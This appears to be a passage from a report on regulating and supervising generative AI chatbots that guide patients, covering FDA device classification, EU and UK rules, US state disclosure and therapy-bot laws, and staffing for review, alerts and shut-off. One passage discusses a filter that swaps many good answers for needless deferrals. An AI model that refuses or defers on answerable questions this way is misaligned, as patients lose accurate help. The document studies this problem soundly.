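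The prompt alone isn't enough to repeat a study exactly, because replies vary between runs and the original model may no longer be available. A team can partly make up for this by publishing invented test conversations with the chatbot's replies. Anyone rebuilding the system on a newer model could then check whether it behaves roughly as the old one did, without seeing any participant's log.

The ethics committee should see the prompt, in confidence if necessary, even if the company objects that it is a trade secret. The committee can't judge whether the study minimises risks without knowing the model's instructions. Journals could also show the prompt to their reviewers in confidence. The reviewers could then check it independently, but other researchers still couldn't use it to repeat the trial.

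## Regulating and supervising use in patient care

Ethics committees usually stop reviewing a chatbot once it moves from research into ordinary care. Laws on medical devices and on disclosing AI use to patients still apply, but the hospital has to arrange most of the supervision itself.

### Repeating a leaflet or adapting it

Suppose one chatbot shows a colonoscopy patient the hospital's approved leaflet one step at a time, and another reads her medicine list and tells her which tablets to stop and when. In the United States, the first probably isn't a medical device, but the second almost certainly is.

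Patient education is not a device function. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software that health professionals use to send patients information about an upcoming procedure. The software may select information to suit the patient, as long as it doesn't assess her or replace a professional's judgement. But FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One example is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from her food, blood sugar and planned exercise.

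The FDA also lists functions that may be devices but for which it doesn't intend to enforce the rules, because the risk is low. The table uses all three documents to classify messages an AI guide might send. These classifications are inferences from the FDA's examples, not rulings.

| Message | Likely US position |
|---|---|
| The approved list of foods to avoid | Not a device |
| The blood-thinner instruction that a nurse chose for this patient | Probably not a device, because a professional made the decision |
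| A reminder to take a prescribed tablet, at a time the patient set | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| A report on known interactions between the patient's medicines | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| "Your last warfarin tablet is on Thursday", worked out by the model | A device |
| An insulin dose that the software calculated | A device |

A generative chatbot can move from one row to another within a conversation. It may first tell a patient to ask her doctor about warfarin, then, three questions later, tell her which day to take her last tablet. The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. It proposed judging risk both by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an account of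 the paper by the law firm Hall Render, explains that a message becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the message less directive.

The firm therefore advises companies to consider what their software is likely to produce as well as what they claim it is for. A hospital can do this by repeatedly asking its leaflet chatbot for advice about medicines and checking whether it gives any. Sending all such questions to staff, as in the colonoscopy plan, protects the patient and makes it easier to argue that the chatbot only educates.

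The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which generative functions are devices, and that formal policy may take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency had received more than 500 comments, which gave it conflicting advice.

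Some generative AI products can reach patients before the FDA has authorised them. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the agency's TEMPO pilot lets participating companies market products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a chatbot already in use has passed an FDA review.

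### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Software that processes a patient's data to guide her treatment is usually a medical device, but software that only stores or displays a leaflet is not. Medical device software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A chatbot that gives advice about blood thinners could fall into a higher class, because a wrong answer might cause a stroke or serious bleeding.

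The EU's AI Act classifies a medical device as "high-risk" if it contains AI and needs this independent assessment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk management, testing, human oversight and information for the organisations that use the system. These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as their starting date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

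In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under rules from 2002. A general-purpose language model isn't a device in itself, but a chatbot that a developer has directed towards a medical purpose probably is. Under these rules, much software still falls into the lowest class, which makers can register without an outside assessment. A hospital may therefore learn less about a chatbot's safety from its British registration than it would from an EU certificate.

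### Telling patients that a machine wrote the message

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout.

The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. It also doesn't cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills. The law concerns only generative AI, so a fixed instruction that a program displays word for word shouldn't need the notice, but a generated answer about lime jelly would. The simplest solution is to show the notice, with a phone number, on every screen.

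The exemption for reviewed messages rests on the assumption that reviewers catch errors. If a nurse approves a wrong draft after a glance, the patient receives it without the label that might have prompted the patient to check it. A hospital can avoid this by keeping the label and adding that a nurse has reviewed the message.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whether or not the chatbot is a medical device.

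US states have also begun to restrict what health chatbots may do. By October 2026, Diaz (2026) had compiled a list of these laws in *13 state healthcare AI laws to know*. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. These bans should not affect chatbots that guide bowel preparation, because that isn't therapy. They could apply to a chatbot that taught trauma patients the treatment from the ANTIDOTE trial, so a hospital in one of those states would need legal advice before using one.

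Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users they are talking to AI, have a procedure for crises, and protect minors. They also commonly ban misleading people about licensed professional services. A chatbot that only gives instructions is probably not a companion under these laws, but the definitions vary.

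Another California law, AB 489, has barred AI systems since January 2026 from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. It would now be risky there to call an animated character a nurse, as the designers of the virtual discharge nurse did in 2009. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* reports three further significant laws, signed around the start of October 2026.

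### Four levels of supervision

Staff can approve each message before the patient sees it, watch conversations live and step in, respond to alerts and review those conversations afterwards, or read only a sample. The table compares these levels of supervision for a hypothetical hospital that guides 2,000 patients a year, each of whom asks five questions. Of the 10,000 replies, 1% are harmful. Staff need one minute to read a reply and three to handle an alert, and they recognise 80% of the harmful replies they read. 500 replies trigger an alert, including half of the harmful ones. For the sampling option, staff read 10% of replies, in weekly reviews.

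| Level | Reading time a year | Wait for the patient | Harmful replies that patients read | Harmful replies not corrected promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each message | 167 hours | Minutes to hours | 20 | 20 |
| Watch live | 167 hours | None | 100 | 20 |
| Alerts and later review | 25 hours | None | 100 | 60 |
| Sample | 17 hours | None | 100 | 100 |

Staff who review the sample find eight of the harmful replies, but usually too late to help the patients who received them. Sampling helps measure how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but it does little to protect individual patients.

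Supervisors need to be available as well as have time to read. Live watching requires someone to be present whenever patients can write, which is 8,760 hours a year if the chatbot is always open. With alerts, someone still has to be on call but can do other work in between. Approval is more flexible because messages can be held until office hours, but a patient who asks at 10 pm whether she may finish her laxative after vomiting needs an answer before morning.

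The weakest assumption is that reviewers recognise 80% of harmful drafts. If they recognised only half, 50 would still reach patients, only slightly fewer than the 60 in the table, and the hospital would be paying for almost seven times as much reading as with alerts.

Such a drop is plausible. The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and the bias grows when time is short. The FDA is referring to clinicians who use decision-support software, but a nurse who approves drafts between other tasks is in much the same position. One of six physicians who worked with an emergency department draft left in its description of an invented splint. An omission is harder to spot than an invented detail, and staying alert is harder when most drafts are fine.

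A hospital can make approval more reliable by showing reviewers the approved passage next to the draft and listing the points the reply must contain. As with plain-language summaries, it can also test reviewers with drafts that contain deliberate errors, provided the program stops those drafts from reaching patients.

There is little evidence from real use, and no study seems to have randomly assigned patients to different levels of supervision. The Therabot trial comes closest to live monitoring, but staff could correct a bad reply only after the participant had received it. The Ash studies tested alerts mainly for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so they don't show how well an alert would detect a wrong fasting time.

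In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests having independent clinicians review samples and asks whether software could supervise other software. As Hall Render notes, the agency acknowledges that someone would also have to evaluate the supervising software. The FDA also asks whether stronger monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Accepting more uncertainty about an AI guide would be reasonable only where staff can correct an error before the patient acts on it.

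A hospital can vary the level of supervision. For colonoscopy preparation, it could watch the first few hundred conversations live, then switch to alerts for most questions and review a random sample to measure errors. Staff would continue to answer medication questions themselves.

### Who does what

Supervision fails if everyone assumes that someone else is responsible. The time limits below are suggestions for colonoscopy preparation.

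| Duty | Who | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own the instruction text | One named clinician, such as the senior endoscopy nurse | Review it yearly, and whenever practice changes |
| Answer alerts | The nurse on duty, with a named deputy | Five minutes for immediate danger; otherwise before the patient would act |
| Switch the chatbot off | Any nurse on duty, without asking permission | At once |
| Switch it on again | The owner of the text and the head of patient safety, together | After they have found and fixed the fault |
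| Tell patients about an error | The clinician responsible for the procedure | Before the patient acts, or the same day if she already has |
| Report changes and faults | The supplier | Changes in advance; dangerous faults within a day |

More people should be able to switch the chatbot off than on, because an hour without it usually does less harm than an hour of wrong instructions. Some patients will be halfway through taking their laxative when the chatbot is switched off, so the screen should then show the approved text and a phone number that somebody answers.

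After an error, staff have to look for other patients who received the same message. Suppose a new model starts wrongly telling patients on Monday that they can drink water until they arrive, and a nurse notices on Wednesday. Staff should search the logs for every conversation since the change and phone the patients with the earliest appointments first. Each patient needs to get the correct instruction and be told plainly that the chatbot was wrong. Otherwise, patients may think they misread the first message and trust the chatbot's next answer.

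The supplier should disclose the model and its version, the test results and the number of conversations they are based on, known failures, and reports from other hospitals. Hall Render recommends that companies also secure audit rights, notice of updates, and plans for incidents and interruptions. These protections are especially important when the supplier rents its model from another company, because the supplier may not know what has changed either.

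The FDA is considering letting makers of general-purpose models describe their models to the agency in confidential files. A device company could, with permission, refer to such a file in its own application. The proposal would not give hospitals access to the files, so they would still have to get the information through their contracts.

Stakeholders disagree about who should carry the main responsibility. The FDA has asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best able to evaluate their tools. The U.S. Chamber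 of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

Both groups would benefit from the rules they propose. The hospital wrote the instructions, knows which patients have insulin at home, and employs the nurse who answers the phone, so it can't hand those duties to a supplier, though the providers are right that it can't inspect a model the way its maker can. A hospital that writes its own prompt around a rented model has taken on much of the developer's work, and should ask a lawyer whether it now legally counts as the manufacturer.

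### What patients, caregivers and nurses accept

Liu and colleagues interviewed 29 patients, 17 family caregivers and 14 nurses in China. The interviewees generally accepted chatbots as an aid to patient education, provided nurses stayed visibly involved. Patients and caregivers wanted nurses to check what chatbots told them. Some suggested introducing chatbots in stages, starting with simple tasks while people still handled the complex ones.

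Patients saw some advantages of chatbots over staff. One patient, who trusted AI more than the doctors at a county hospital, remarked that a chatbot is never in a bad mood. Caregivers felt better prepared for conversations with clinicians. The nurses hoped that chatbots would take over repetitive explanations, especially after discharge.

The nurses also expected extra work. Some already had patients who questioned their advice after consulting a chatbot, or who brought information that had little to do with their illness. One nurse described a patient who was "only half convinced" after a very clear explanation. A nurse with 18 months' experience worried that the chatbot's answers were more comprehensive than her own knowledge.

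Some patients hid their chatbot use from staff because they feared a bad reaction. Wrong answers could then take longer to discover. When the hospital provides the chatbot, nurses can ask, "What did it tell you about your medicines?", and patients have less reason to be embarrassed.

Nurses considered chatbots best suited to low-risk subjects such as diet and exercise. That makes sense for general health advice, but a mistake about food before a colonoscopy can spoil the procedure. Hospitals should therefore base the level of supervision on the consequences of a wrong answer, whatever the subject.

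These interviews recorded attitudes toward AI guides, not the results of using one. The participants knew chatbots mostly as general tools, and the nurses had not yet used one directly in teaching patients. The patients' average age was 38 and most were fairly well educated, whereas many patients who need a colonoscopy are older. The interviewees doubted that chatbots would suit older people, although some older patients were keen to learn so they could depend less on their children. Interviews often took place at the bedside in shared wards, which may have discouraged criticism.

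### How much supervision is enough

The strongest practical argument for lighter supervision is the shortage of staff. If a nurse has to read every message, the chatbot may save her little time, and a hospital might not offer it at all. But a shortage also means that alerts go unanswered. A hospital without enough staff to answer alerts should restrict what the chatbot is allowed to generate before it reduces supervision.

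Existing care also contains errors, and hardly anyone supervises it as closely. Nobody reads transcripts of nurses' phone calls, and the procedures that Ohio State's medical centre has to postpone show that the usual instructions often fail. Requiring a chatbot to be perfect could leave patients with worse instructions than the chatbot would have given. However, a nurse's mistake usually affects one patient, while a fault in a chatbot's prompt can affect every patient until someone notices. Comparing chatbots with existing care also requires error rates for both on the same questions, which hospitals rarely have.

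Caution also has drawbacks. The filter tried on colonoscopy answers would have replaced many good answers with deferrals for each harmful one it removed. The FDA's paper treats sending people to care needlessly as a risk, alongside failing to send them, because it can cause anxiety, waste resources and reduce trust. A hospital can reduce needless deferrals without supervising less by having staff review the deferred questions each month and add answers to the common ones to the approved text.

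The main argument for heavier supervision is that patients often can't recognise a wrong answer. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that, for this reason, tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that an FDA advisory committee on mental health devices was also concerned that nobody would catch the software's errors or missed cues without a professional present. The best counterargument is that fixed text prevents many of these errors more reliably than a human reader does. But fixed text can't replace a person who notices that a patient sounds confused, so the argument for supervision still holds for patients who are frail, frightened or alone.

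Rare harms may not show up in testing, so a hospital should supervise a new chatbot closely until it knows more. This risk can't justify the same effort forever, so the hospital should decide in advance how many conversations staff will read and what error rate would allow them to read fewer.

Supervision is hardest at night, because patients are drinking laxative at home while few staff are on duty. If nobody can answer alerts overnight, the chatbot should stop generating answers and show only the approved instructions, the emergency number and the time a nurse will be back.
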